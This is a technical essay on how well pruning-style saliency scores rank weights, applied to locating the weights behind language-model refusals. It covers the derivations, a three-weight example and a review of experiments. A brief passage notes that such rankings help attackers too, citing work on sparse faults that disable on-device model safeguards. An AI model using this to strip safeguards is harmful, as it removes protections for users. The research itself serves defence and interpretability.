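# How reliable second-order saliency scores are for locating safety-relevant weights

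## What a saliency score estimates and why it is used to look for safety-relevant weights

A saliency score estimates how much a neural network's error would change if one of its weights were set to zero. Engineers first used these scores to shrink networks, since deleting a weight with a score near zero saves memory and computing time while barely changing the error. AI safety researchers now use them to find the weights behind a language model's refusals of dangerous requests, or behind its ability to answer them, so that they can protect, alter or remove those weights. Exact scores would work for both purposes, but the scores used in practice leave out parts of the calculation. Omissions that are harmless in compression can lead safety researchers to identify the wrong weights.

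### Weights, loss and curvature

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights set during training and passes the result on. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera and Ameen, 2021), a survey of more than 150 studies, reports that the image classifier ResNet50 has over 25 million weights. The language models in safety studies have between one billion and seventy billion weights, arranged in large matrices.

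Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a single number for how badly the model's predictions fit a set of examples. For a language model, an example is a prompt together with a response, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that response:

$$L = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$$

A response with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. If a researcher computes the loss on refusals of harmful requests, it is low when the model is likely to refuse. If they compute it on harmful answers instead, it is low when the model is likely to give those answers. The examples used to compute a saliency score are called the calibration data, and they determine which behaviour the score is about.

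The gradient $g$ and the Hessian $H$ describe how the loss $L$ responds to changes in the weights. The gradient has one entry per weight, $g_i = \partial L/\partial w_i$, which is the slope of the loss as that weight moves and the others stay fixed. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L/\partial w_i \partial w_j$. A diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the curvature for weight $i$, or how fast its slope changes as the weight moves. An off-diagonal entry $H_{ij}$ is how fast the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves, so it measures how strongly the two weights interact.

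With these, a Taylor expansion approximates the change in loss that follows from any small change $\Delta w$ in the weights:

$$\Delta L = g^\top \Delta w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top H\, \Delta w + O(\lVert \Delta w \rVert^3)$$

The first term on the right is the first-order term, the slope times the step. The second-order term comes next and contains all the curvature and pairwise interactions. The remainder grows with the cube of the step, and most methods treat it as negligible.

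Pruning means setting weights to zero and keeping them there. Removing weight $k$ is a step of $-w_k$, so the expansion gives $\Delta L_k \approx -g_k w_k + \tfrac{1}{2} H_{kk} w_k^2$. Removing a whole set $S$ adds a term for each pair in it:

$$\Delta L_S \approx \sum_{k \in S} \left( -g_k w_k + \tfrac{1}{2} H_{kk} w_k^2 \right) + \sum_{i<j \in S} H_{ij} w_i w_j$$

An invented example shows how size, curvature and interaction affect the loss when weights are removed. A network is at a point where the gradient is zero, with one weight of 0.5 and curvature 0.2, and another of 0.1 and curvature 20. Removing the larger weight raises the loss by 0.025, while removing the smaller one raises it by 0.1, four times as much, because its curvature is so much higher. If the off-diagonal Hessian entry for the two weights is −1, removing both raises the loss by only 0.075, which is less than removing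 the smaller weight alone.

In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined saliency as the change in the objective caused by deleting a parameter. They judged it "prohibitively laborious" to measure this by deleting each parameter in turn from a network of about 2,600, so they estimated it instead. Second-order estimates use the Hessian, the matrix of the objective's second derivatives, but the full matrix is also impractical to compute because it has about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with eight billion weights. Most methods therefore simplify it. The diagonal approximation keeps each weight's own curvature and drops the interactions between weights. The identity approximation treats the curvature as the same for every weight, so the score depends only on the weight's size.

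### Three uses of a ranking in safety work

The oldest reason for locating safety-relevant weights is to protect them. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can weaken the model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope behind much of this research, which is that freezing the critical weights and training the rest will keep the model both safe and adaptable. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a procedure and reports that safety fell by no more than 1% over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

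They also used their ranking for the opposite purpose, to choose which weights to change. In a model with weak safeguards, they trained only the highest-ranked 1% of weights on safe examples. After 100 training steps, the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, had dropped by more than 50%. This approach is attractive because a small edit in the right place should leave the model's other abilities unchanged.

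A third group of researchers wants to remove a capability. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights to zero, chosen for their role in producing harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was attacked by appending an optimised string to each request, the average harmfulness of its answers fell from 0.281 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

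The terms used in work on removal come from machine unlearning, which began with requests to delete personal data from trained models. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as before. In safety work, the two sets need not come from the training data. The forget set contains examples of what an edit should remove, such as answers with hazardous knowledge, and the retain set contains examples of what it should leave unchanged.

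A ranking of weights by saliency is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) studies how sparse faults could disable a model's safeguards, partly by locating individual weights whose removal hurts safety behaviour more than ordinary usefulness.

### From the bottom of the ranking to the top

Compression removes the weights with the lowest scores, so it depends on the bottom of the ranking being accurate. If an important weight is ranked there by mistake, removing it will damage the network. Mistakes higher in the ranking have almost no effect, because every weight above the cutoff is kept regardless of its exact rank.

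Locating safety-relevant weights depends on the top of the ranking. Suppose a score wrongly puts 100,000 unimportant weights at the top of a ranking of eight billion. An engineer who prunes the lower half would never notice, because the network would just keep a few weights it could have spared. But at the sparsity that Orgad and colleagues used, the located set in a model of that size holds only about 40,000 to 80,000 weights, so the misplaced ones would fill it completely. A score can therefore work very well for compression and still fail to locate safety-relevant weights, since compression doesn't test the top of the ranking.

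Removing a badly located set of weights may have no visible effect, and a researcher could misread this as evidence that the behaviour has no compact location. As a control, Orgad and colleagues removed random weights matched to their located set in number, position by module, and size. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed, which they expected because the great majority of individual weights in a large model are unimportant. In another control, they kept their located set and removed the weights ranked just below it. Harmfulness fell, but by less than when they removed the located set. The gap was wide in the two Qwen models and modest in Llama. Their ranking was therefore informative near the top, at least in those models, but it used a first-order score, so the result does not carry over to scores based on curvature.

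Magnitude alone is a poor guide to which weights matter most. Some models contain "super weights", single weights whose removal cripples the whole model. One way to look for them is by magnitude, but *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing the top-magnitude positions in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it had no effect. The largest weights in the Qwen model (1.20) were bigger than those in OLMo-1B (0.83), where removing such weights is destructive.

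Pruning also uses the score for a different purpose, which is to find the weights a model needs for everything it does. Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, object to reusing pruning criteria because pruning finds the parameters that maintain performance, which is not what unlearning needs. A weight that helps the model produce grammatical English will score high on refusals, because refusals are in English. To find weights for one behaviour, a researcher has to compare at least two scores, one from examples of that behaviour and one from ordinary text, and errors in both affect which weights are selected.

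The direction of a weight's effect also matters when looking for safety-relevant weights. Compression can usually ignore direction because it looks for weights with little effect either way. But some weights promote a model's harmful answers and others suppress them, and removing the second kind would make the model more harmful. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign of their score for this reason. A score made only of diagonal curvature, $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{kk}w_k^2$, cannot distinguish the two kinds, because at a minimum of the loss $H_{kk}$ is never negative and so neither is the score.

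### Four sources of error

Saliency scores differ in which terms of the expansion they keep. Classical pruning drops the first-order term, on the assumption that training has brought the gradient to about zero. That assumption holds for the loss that training minimised, but not for a loss on refusals alone or on a forget set. Bao and colleagues point out in their derivation that if the gradient over all the data is zero, the gradients over the retain and forget sets must be equal and opposite, but neither has to be zero. Many safety studies instead keep the gradient and drop the curvature.

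The choice of score has large effects. Qi and colleagues added random noise to the 1% of weights in Llama3-8B ranked highest by each of several scores. Attack success on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, rose from 15.3% to 59.1% with their own score and to at most 37.6% with the others. With randomly chosen weights, it reached 15.6%. Their score multiplies the gradient by a standard deviation meant to capture how far a weight is likely to move, while its main rivals multiply the gradient by the weight itself, which is how far the weight moves when it is set to zero. A test with noise is therefore weak evidence about which score best predicts the effect of setting weights to zero.

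Curvature has to be estimated. Foster and colleagues replace second derivatives with the diagonal of the Fisher information because it requires only first derivatives. This diagonal is the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-probabilities to each weight. The substitution is valid only under certain conditions, and safety studies have the added difficulty of small samples. In the replication by Li and colleagues, two of the scores were each computed from 128 examples.

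A Taylor expansion is accurate for small changes, but setting a weight to zero changes it by its full magnitude. Doubling the change makes the leading term of the neglected remainder eight times larger. Nearly all these scores increase with the size of the weight, so the top-ranked weights tend to be large. The approximation is therefore likely to be least accurate for the weights where safety work relies on it.

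When several weights are removed together, the effect also depends on how they interact. Adding up their separate scores ignores the interactions between every pair, and a set of 50,000 weights contains about 1.25 billion pairs. Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps every second derivative. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), they found that simpler scores "often remove the wrong weights".

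### The scores that safety studies use

Much of the research on safety-relevant weights does not compute the curvature of a safety loss. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adopted two scores from the pruning literature, SNIP and Wanda, and later studies have followed it. In the table, $x_j$ stands for the inputs a weight receives across the calibration data.

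| Score | Formula for one weight | What it estimates | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | $\lvert w_{ij}\, g_{ij} \rvert$, averaged over examples | First-order change in loss after removal | Wei and colleagues; Orgad and colleagues, with the sign kept |
| Wanda | $\lvert w_{ij} \rvert \, \lVert x_j \rVert_2$ | Change in the output of the weight's own layer | Wei and colleagues; *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* |
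| Expected Safety Impact | $\lvert \sigma(w_{ij})\, \partial S/\partial w_{ij} \rvert$ | First-order change in $S$, a safety rating from a second model | Qi and colleagues |

Wanda is a diagonal second-order score, although its formula doesn't make this obvious. The squared error in a layer's output is an exact quadratic function of that layer's weights, and the square of a weight's Wanda score is the error caused by removing that weight. But this error is the wrong loss for finding safety-relevant weights, because it measures how much the layer's output changes, regardless of whether the change affects a refusal.

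Li and colleagues compared SNIP and Wanda with three other methods. SafeNeuron scores a row or column of a matrix by how much the model's internal representation changes when that row or column is removed. SafeLayer compares the representations of harmful and harmless inputs layer by layer. NLSR ranks entries by magnitude in LoRA matrices, which are small add-on matrices that hold the changes from fine-tuning. None of these methods uses second derivatives of a safety loss.

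Some unlearning and repair methods do use curvature. Foster and colleagues shrink the weights whose diagonal Fisher information is high on the forget set relative to all the training data; they tested this on image classifiers. Bao and colleagues combine a gradient on the forget set with diagonal Fisher information on the retain set, and score whole attention heads and filters instead of single weights. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) approximates the inverse Hessian of a retain loss over LoRA matrices and uses it to steer an update to the model, without ranking weights. Direct evidence on how well second-order scores rank single weights comes mostly from compression, where the aim was not to identify the highest-scoring weights.

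## Choosing between magnitude, diagonal and full-Hessian scores

Most pruning research uses one of four scores: magnitude, the diagonal score of Optimal Brain Damage, the full-Hessian score of Optimal Brain Surgeon, or the first-order score SNIP. These scores keep different terms of the Taylor expansion and also describe different operations. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and SNIP estimate the effect of setting one weight to zero while the others stay fixed, whereas Optimal Brain Surgeon lets the others shift to compensate. Safety researchers who zero a located set of weights usually leave the rest of the model alone, so Optimal Brain Surgeon isn't automatically the best score for them, even though it uses the most curvature information.

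### Magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues derived their score from three assumptions. Training has converged, so the gradient is zero and the first-order term disappears. The loss is close to quadratic, so terms above the second order are negligible. The cost of deleting several weights is the sum of the costs of deleting each one, which amounts to ignoring the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. What remains for weight $i$ is

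$$s_i^{\text{diag}} = \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2$$

If one weight is removed and the others stay fixed, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian don't affect the second-order estimate of the change in loss. The only non-zero entry in $\Delta w$ is $-w_i$, and every off-diagonal term in $\Delta w^\top H \Delta w$ contains the change in some other weight, which is zero. At a minimum of the loss, the diagonal score is therefore correct to second order, however strongly the weights interact. Interactions matter only when several weights are removed together or when the remaining weights change.

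The diagonal also takes only about as much compute as the gradient. Le Cun and colleagues calculate it by passing second derivatives backwards through the network, layer by layer.

Magnitude pruning adds the identity approximation, which treats the curvature $H_{ii}$ as the same constant $c$ for every weight. The diagonal score then becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} c\, w_i^2$, which ranks weights in the same order as $|w_i|$. Hassibi and Stork describe this as assuming an isotropic Hessian, one with equal curvature in every direction. Despite this assumption, magnitude pruning has done well in compression. Vadera and Ameen report that Han and colleagues (2015) cut the number of weights in the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 by factors of 9 and 12, by repeatedly removing weights below a threshold and fine-tuning the rest.

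Magnitude scores are limited in safety work because they don't use calibration data. A weight gets the same score whether the researcher is studying refusals, chemistry or French grammar, so linking it to a particular behaviour requires other evidence, such as a comparison with a second model.

Some scores that combine size and curvature depart from the expansion. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) divides the diagonal score by $|w_i|$, the distance from the weight to zero, and ranks weights by $H_{ii}|w_i|$. This is proportional to the predicted loss increase per unit of movement, and it can reverse the order. A weight of 1 with curvature 1 has a diagonal score of 0.5, and a weight of 0.1 with curvature 20 has a diagonal score of 0.1. Ranked by $H_{ii}|w_i|$, the smaller weight scores 2 and the larger one scores 1. The diagonal score is the right choice for predicting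 the effect of setting a weight to zero.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork also assume a converged network and a quadratic loss, but they keep the whole Hessian. They then look for the change in all the weights that removes weight $i$ at the lowest cost. Formally, they minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta w^\top H \Delta w$ subject to $e_i^\top \Delta w + w_i = 0$, where $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The constraint forces weight $i$ to zero and leaves the others free. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the quantity to minimise is

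$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta w^\top H \Delta w + \lambda\,(e_i^\top \Delta w + w_i)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta w$ to zero gives $\Delta w = -\lambda H^{-1} e_i$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\lambda = w_i / [H^{-1}]_{ii}$. The best adjustment and its cost are then

$$\Delta w = -\frac{w_i}{[H^{-1}]_{ii}}\, H^{-1} e_i, \qquad s_i^{\text{OBS}} = \frac{w_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

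The procedure removes the weight with the lowest score, applies the adjustment to all the others, and repeats. It needs an invertible Hessian, which an unpruned network normally lacks, so Hassibi and Stork add a small constant (between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$) to the diagonal.

The denominator is easy to misread. $[H^{-1}]_{ii}$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of the inverse matrix, which equals $1/H_{ii}$ only when weight $i$ interacts with no other weight. An equivalent formula makes the relation to the diagonal score clearer. Write $R$ for the remaining weights and $h_i$ for the column of Hessian entries that link them to weight $i$. Then

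$$s_i^{\text{OBS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} w_i^2 \left( H_{ii} - h_i^\top H_{RR}^{-1} h_i \right)$$

In *SVD-Surgeon*, Safari and Hutter (2026) derive the general version of this formula. They interpret its first term as the increase in loss from removal when everything else stays fixed, and its second as the reduction in that increase from adjusting whatever remains. The reduction is never negative when $H$ is positive definite, so a weight's Surgeon score can't exceed its diagonal score.

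A weight can have a low Surgeon score because the loss is flat along it or because other weights can be adjusted to compensate for its removal. An engineer can delete the weight in either case. But in the second case, the current model may still need the weight to refuse a request, and zeroing it without adjusting the others would show this. A researcher who looks only at the weights with the highest Surgeon scores would miss such a weight.

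### The first-order score

SNIP keeps the term that the other scores drop. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, multiply each weight by a switch $c_i$, which is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent. The exact effect of removing the connection is the difference in loss between $c_i = 1$ and $c_i = 0$. That is too slow to measure for every connection, so they use the derivative at $c_i = 1$ instead. By the chain rule,

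$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i} = w_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = w_i g_i, \qquad s_i^{\text{SNIP}} = |w_i g_i|$$

Each weight's score is divided by the sum of the scores over all weights, which doesn't affect the ranking. A single forward and backward pass gives the score for every weight.

Following a weight on its way to zero shows what SNIP leaves out. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* writes the path as $w_i(t) = (1-t)w_i$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and expands the loss along it:

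$$\Delta L(t) \approx -t\, w_i g_i + \tfrac{1}{2} t^2 H_{ii} w_i^2$$

SNIP treats the slope of the loss at a weight's current value as constant all the way to zero. When the weight is fully removed, the first-order term exceeds the second-order term in magnitude only if $|g_i| > \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} |w_i|$. For a weight $w_i = 0.5$ with curvature $H_{ii} = 4$, the gradient's magnitude would have to exceed 1.

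Lee and colleagues designed the SNIP score for networks that have not yet been trained, where gradients are large. They computed it on one batch of 100 or 128 images, removed the low-scoring connections and then trained what was left. Later training can make up for some bad choices, but a researcher zeroing weights in a finished model can't rely on that. They chose SNIP over magnitude and Hessian scores partly because those depend on the scale of the weights, which normalisation layers can alter. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) adopted SNIP because it had worked in a single shot without fine-tuning.

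At an exact minimum, the average gradient is zero, so the score $|w_i g_i|$ is zero for every weight and can't rank them. The version that Wei and colleagues used on safety data takes the absolute value for each example before averaging. Gradients on individual examples are usually nonzero even at a minimum, so this score stays positive. But it ignores the sign of each example's gradient, which makes it behave more like an estimate of curvature from squared gradients. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.1 on half of the examples and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, the weight gets a score of 0.1 even though the average loss doesn't change.

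The gradient of a safety loss is usually not zero, so it makes sense to keep both the first-order term and the diagonal second-order term, with the sign. Full-Hessian methods can also include the gradient, as *WoodFisher* (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) does in an extension of its Optimal Brain Surgeon-type method.

### When each ranking is correct

At a minimum of the loss, the diagonal score correctly ranks the removal of single weights if the loss is close to quadratic over the distance each weight moves. Ranking sets correctly requires a stronger condition. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves, for whole units of a network, that if the curvature is diagonal, the increases in loss add up, so removing the $k$ units with the lowest scores raises the loss less than removing any other set of $k$. Otherwise, cross terms also affect the increase in loss, and *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (Sun,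 Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds them to each weight's score.

Magnitude ranks single removals correctly only if sorting by $w_i^2$ gives the same order as sorting by $H_{ii} w_i^2$. For two weights with $|w_a| > |w_b|$, that means

$$\frac{H_{aa}}{H_{bb}} > \left( \frac{w_b}{w_a} \right)^2$$

If one weight is three times as large as another, it also has the higher diagonal score as long as its curvature is more than a ninth of the other's. Equal curvature is therefore sufficient but not necessary for magnitude to work. Magnitude also works when larger weights have larger curvature, or when weights vary much more in size than in curvature. It fails when large weights lie in flat directions of the loss, which could be why zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect.

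Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, makes magnitude more accurate than it would otherwise be. Suppose training minimises $L + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i^2$ and has converged. The gradient of the total is zero, so the gradient of $L$ alone is $g_i = -\lambda w_i$, and the cost of removing weight $i$ is

$$\Delta L_i \approx \lambda w_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2 = \left( \lambda + \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} \right) w_i^2$$

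The L2 penalty adds the same constant, $\lambda$, to every weight's curvature term, which reduces the relative differences in curvature. When $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature of the unpenalized loss, magnitude ranks weights in nearly the same order as the second-order scores. At a minimum of the penalized loss, SNIP and magnitude also give identical rankings, since $|w_i g_i| = \lambda w_i^2$, provided that SNIP uses the unpenalized gradient averaged over the training data. These results don't carry over to a separate loss on safety data, because its gradient has no such fixed relation to the weights.

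### An example with three weights

A network with three weights is enough to show how these rankings can disagree. The network is at a minimum of its loss, with

$$w = (0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0.9), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3.8 & 0 \\ 3.8 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Weights 1 and 2 interact strongly, and weight 3 interacts with neither. The diagonal score of weight 1 is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. The upper-left block of $H$ has determinant $16 - 14.44 = 1.56$, so $[H^{-1}]_{11} = 4/1.56 \approx 2.56$ and the Surgeon score of weight 1 is $0.25 / (2 \times 2.56) \approx 0.049$. The table gives the scores for all three weights, then shows the two curvature scores again with weight 3's curvature lowered from 1 to 0.1.

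| Weight | $w_i^2$ | Diagonal, $H_{33}=1$ | Surgeon, $H_{33}=1$ | Diagonal, $H_{33}=0.1$ | Surgeon, $H_{33}=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.5 | 0.049 |
| 2 (−0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.5 | 0.049 |
| 3 (0.9) | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.0405 | 0.0405 |

SNIP gives zero for all three, because the gradient is zero.

With $H_{33} = 1$, magnitude and Surgeon both rank weight 3 as the most important, while the diagonal score ranks it as the least important. The diagonal score is right when one weight is zeroed and the others stay fixed, because zeroing weight 1 raises the loss by 0.5 and zeroing weight 3 raises it by only 0.405. A researcher who used magnitude to find the most important weight in this sense would wrongly pick weight 3, and a check against the Surgeon score would appear to confirm that choice. The two scores agree by accident, since magnitude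 does not account for the interaction that lowers the Surgeon scores of weights 1 and 2.

The Surgeon scores for those two weights are low because the loss depends mostly on their sum. The curvature is 7.8 when both move in the same direction and 0.2 when they move in opposite directions. The values 0.5 and −0.5 sum to zero, and deleting weight 1 leaves a sum of −0.5. The Surgeon adjustment then moves weight 2 from −0.5 to −0.025, nearly deleting it as well. This brings the sum back close to zero and reduces the increase in loss from 0.5 to 0.049.

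If the researcher plans to retrain after deleting a weight, the diagonal score leads to the wrong choice, weight 3. No other weight can compensate for its removal, so the loss stays 0.405 higher after retraining. Magnitude pruning deletes weight 1 or weight 2, which raises the loss by 0.5 at first but by only 0.049 once the other has been adjusted. Hassibi and Stork state that, to second order and before any retraining, the error after magnitude pruning is at least as large as after Optimal Brain Damage, which in turn is at least as large as after Optimal Brain Surgeon. The errors in the example follow this order (0.5, 0.405 and 0.049), but after retraining, magnitude pruning has a lower error than Optimal Brain Damage.

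With $H_{33} = 0.1$, magnitude gives the wrong ranking for both operations. Both curvature scores now rank weight 3 as the least important, while magnitude still ranks it as the most important. Magnitude ranks weight 3 correctly for plain removal only if $H_{33}$ exceeds about 1.23, but for removal with adjustment, 0.12 is enough. So for the same model, whether a magnitude ranking is correct can depend on what the researcher does after deleting the weight.

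### The experiments of 1989 to 1993

Le Cun and colleagues tested the diagonal score on a network that read handwritten and printed digits. It had about 100,000 connections, many sharing weights, so there were 2,578 separate weights to score. The training set had about 9,300 examples and the test set 3,350. Deleting weights in order of diagonal score raised the error much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot.

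Le Cun and colleagues also compared the predicted error, which is the sum of the deleted weights' scores, with the actual error. The two agreed up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights, after which the actual error rose above the prediction. They attribute the gap to off-diagonal terms, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and to higher-order terms, which grow as larger weights are deleted. Agreement on the total is weaker evidence than a correct ranking of the weights would be, because errors in individual scores can cancel in a sum over 800 weights. Those 800 were also the lowest-scoring weights in the network. With retraining, performance stayed almost the same up to about 1,500 deletions.

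In the same work, the scores suggested that large groups of weights were expendable in an earlier digit network with 10,000 weights, and the researchers removed an entire layer. The loss, measured as squared error, rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on new data, yet the network classified more of the test digits correctly than before. Saliency scores predict changes in the loss, which may not match changes in behaviour, so a score computed on the probability of refusals could similarly mispredict how often a model refuses.

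Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a network small enough to show which deletion was right. It had nine weights and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They trained it to zero error and had each method pick one weight to delete. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different one. After the deletions chosen by magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage, further training could not bring the error back to zero. After the deletion chosen by Optimal Brain Surgeon, that method's adjustment of the remaining weights restored zero error without further training. When they repeated the experiment from other starting points, Optimal Brain Surgeon picked a correct weight every time, while magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage did so only sometimes.

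This doesn't contradict the result that the diagonal score is correct for single removals. Hassibi and Stork judged a deletion by whether the network could still solve XOR after the other weights had changed, which the diagonal score doesn't predict. The Hessians they measured are relevant to both operations. In every problem they examined, many off-diagonal entries were about as large as the diagonal ones. The networks were very small, but the finding means nobody should assume a Hessian is diagonal without checking.

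They also used Surgeon to prune networks trained on the MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks in which a network learns to classify examples. The starting networks were the best performers in an earlier competition. Surgeon reduced them from 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4, with no loss of accuracy on training or test examples. This shows that Surgeon can remove most of the weights in these networks, but the comparison was with unpruned networks, so we don't know how many the diagonal score could have removed.

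*Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Hassibi, Stork and colleagues, 1993) directly compared its full-Hessian method with Optimal Brain Damage, which uses only the diagonal. The researchers trained a 64-weight network to separate two overlapping categories of random points, then pruned it with each method. They retrained the network for 60 rounds after every Optimal Brain Damage deletion, but after each Surgeon deletion they made only the weight adjustment that the method itself calculates. The training errors were about equal for the first few deletions. Surgeon's was then lower until the 24th deletion, where the researchers suspect that the quadratic approximation broke down. The error on new data fell steadily over Surgeon's first 22 deletions but drifted upwards under Optimal Brain Damage.

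In a network that controlled the voltage in a photocopier, the test error was 0.0124 before pruning. After pruning to 34 weights, it was 0.012 with Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 with Optimal Brain Damage. Hassibi and colleagues partly blame the difference on the retraining used with Optimal Brain Damage, which lets the network fit noise in the training data again. The two methods therefore differed both in which weights they removed and in how the remaining weights were adjusted, and these experiments can't fully separate the effects.

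A version of Optimal Brain Surgeon that needs less computation keeps only five directions of the inverse Hessian. On the three MONK's problems it left 28, 27 and 11 weights, while the full method left 14, 16 and 4 in the same test. In this case, keeping only some of the interactions between weights was not enough to match the full method.

### Choosing the weights or adjusting the rest

Later work has separated the two effects, and most of Surgeon's advantage appears to come from the adjustment. *S3* (Ghriss, 2026) pruned Qwen3 language models by removing two of every four adjacent weights, then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The unpruned 1.7-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 21.05. Pruning raised it to 125.75 with a diagonal score and no adjustment, 56.36 with SparseGPT (a fast approximation of Surgeon), and 46.26 with a fuller version of Surgeon.

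SparseGPT scores weights one at a time. On a single layer, Ghriss replaced its choices with an exhaustive search over the six ways to keep two weights out of four, but this didn't reduce the error. The fuller adjustment also didn't always help. In the model with 0.6 billion weights, it gave a perplexity of 154.16, worse than SparseGPT's 126.23, which Ghriss attributes to an unreliable inverse Hessian in the last layers.

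Safari and Hutter found much the same with a different kind of parameter. They break each weight matrix into components, each with a singular value that measures its strength, and remove some of them. Removing half of the parameters in OPT-1.3B gave a perplexity of 47.79 without adjustment. With adjustment, it was 31.29 when they chose components by size and 31.39 when they chose by Surgeon score. The choice mattered more under extreme compression. With 80% of OPT-6.7B removed, perplexity was 316 by size and 280 by Surgeon score, though neither model would be usable. Size also carried more information than usual here, because the method they built on first rescales the components using calibration data.

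These results concern the lowest-ranked weights, and Ghriss measured curvature from each layer's output error, not from the model's loss. They still weaken one argument for using Surgeon scores to locate safety-relevant weights, which is that Surgeon works well in compression. That success depends largely on adjusting the remaining weights, a step researchers skip when they only zero weights.

Retraining can also change which score does best. In *A Comparative Study of Neural Network Compression*, Baktash, Natale and Viennot (2019) alternated pruning with retraining on small networks with one hidden layer, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and three harder variants. Magnitude did at least as well as Optimal Brain Damage, and consistently better once very few weights remained, which reverses the 1989 result. Retraining favoured magnitude by letting the remaining weights compensate,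 as in the three-weight example. The magnitude method also came with penalties on large weights, which make size a better guide to importance. Baktash and colleagues cite the failure of the diagonal assumption as an explanation.

### Pruning before fine-tuning

*A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer* (Iurada, Occhiena and Tommasi, 2025) compared all these levels of approximation on two larger, pre-trained image classifiers. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, like most language models. The study used versions of each from several kinds of pre-training and removed between 36% and 83% of the weights before any fine-tuning.

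One study ranked weights by magnitude, by a diagonal score, and by a block-diagonal score that keeps the interactions within each layer. It computed the block-diagonal score by using K-FAC, which stores those interactions in compressed form, in the Surgeon formula. It also tested SNIP and two related scores. Instead of applying Surgeon's adjustment to the remaining weights, it retrained them by gradient descent. The study measured accuracy both before and after retraining, and the measurements from before show how well each score chose weights when nothing compensated for the removals.

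The best score depended on the architecture. In the ResNet-50 models, magnitude and the block-diagonal score preserved accuracy up to high levels of pruning, while the diagonal score and SNIP lost accuracy at much lower levels. In the ViT models, only the diagonal and block-diagonal scores were reliable, and magnitude did worse. SNIP did worse than the best curvature scores in both architectures, as theory predicts for models near a minimum.

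Adding curvature made the ranking worse in ResNet-50, which is surprising because the true diagonal can only help when weights are removed one at a time. The researchers removed at least a third of the network at once, so interactions among the removed weights could explain the result. Errors in the curvature estimates, which came from squared gradients on 500 images per task, could also explain it. The block-diagonal score, K-FAC, used the same images and did well. This favours interactions, but K-FAC also averages over many weights and may have smoothed out some of the noise, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

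The ViT results are the closer match for work on language models, and they favour curvature over magnitude. But they come from image classification and test whether the lowest-ranked weights are expendable. A researcher locating refusal weights in a transformer has some reason to prefer the diagonal score to magnitude, but should still measure the effect of zeroing the top-ranked weights.

Iurada and colleagues also tested how much a ranking depends on the task. They divided 100 kinds of image into ten tasks, such as birds, vehicles and furniture, computed the scores on one task, and tested the pruned model on the other nine. With the better scores, the model kept about as much of its accuracy on the unseen tasks as on the task used for scoring. Retraining on that one task never reduced accuracy on the others, and often raised it. So the lowest-ranked weights were largely redundant for all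 ten tasks. If the same is true of language models, a weight with a low score on refusals will often be one that the model hardly uses for anything.

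## Estimating curvature in a large model

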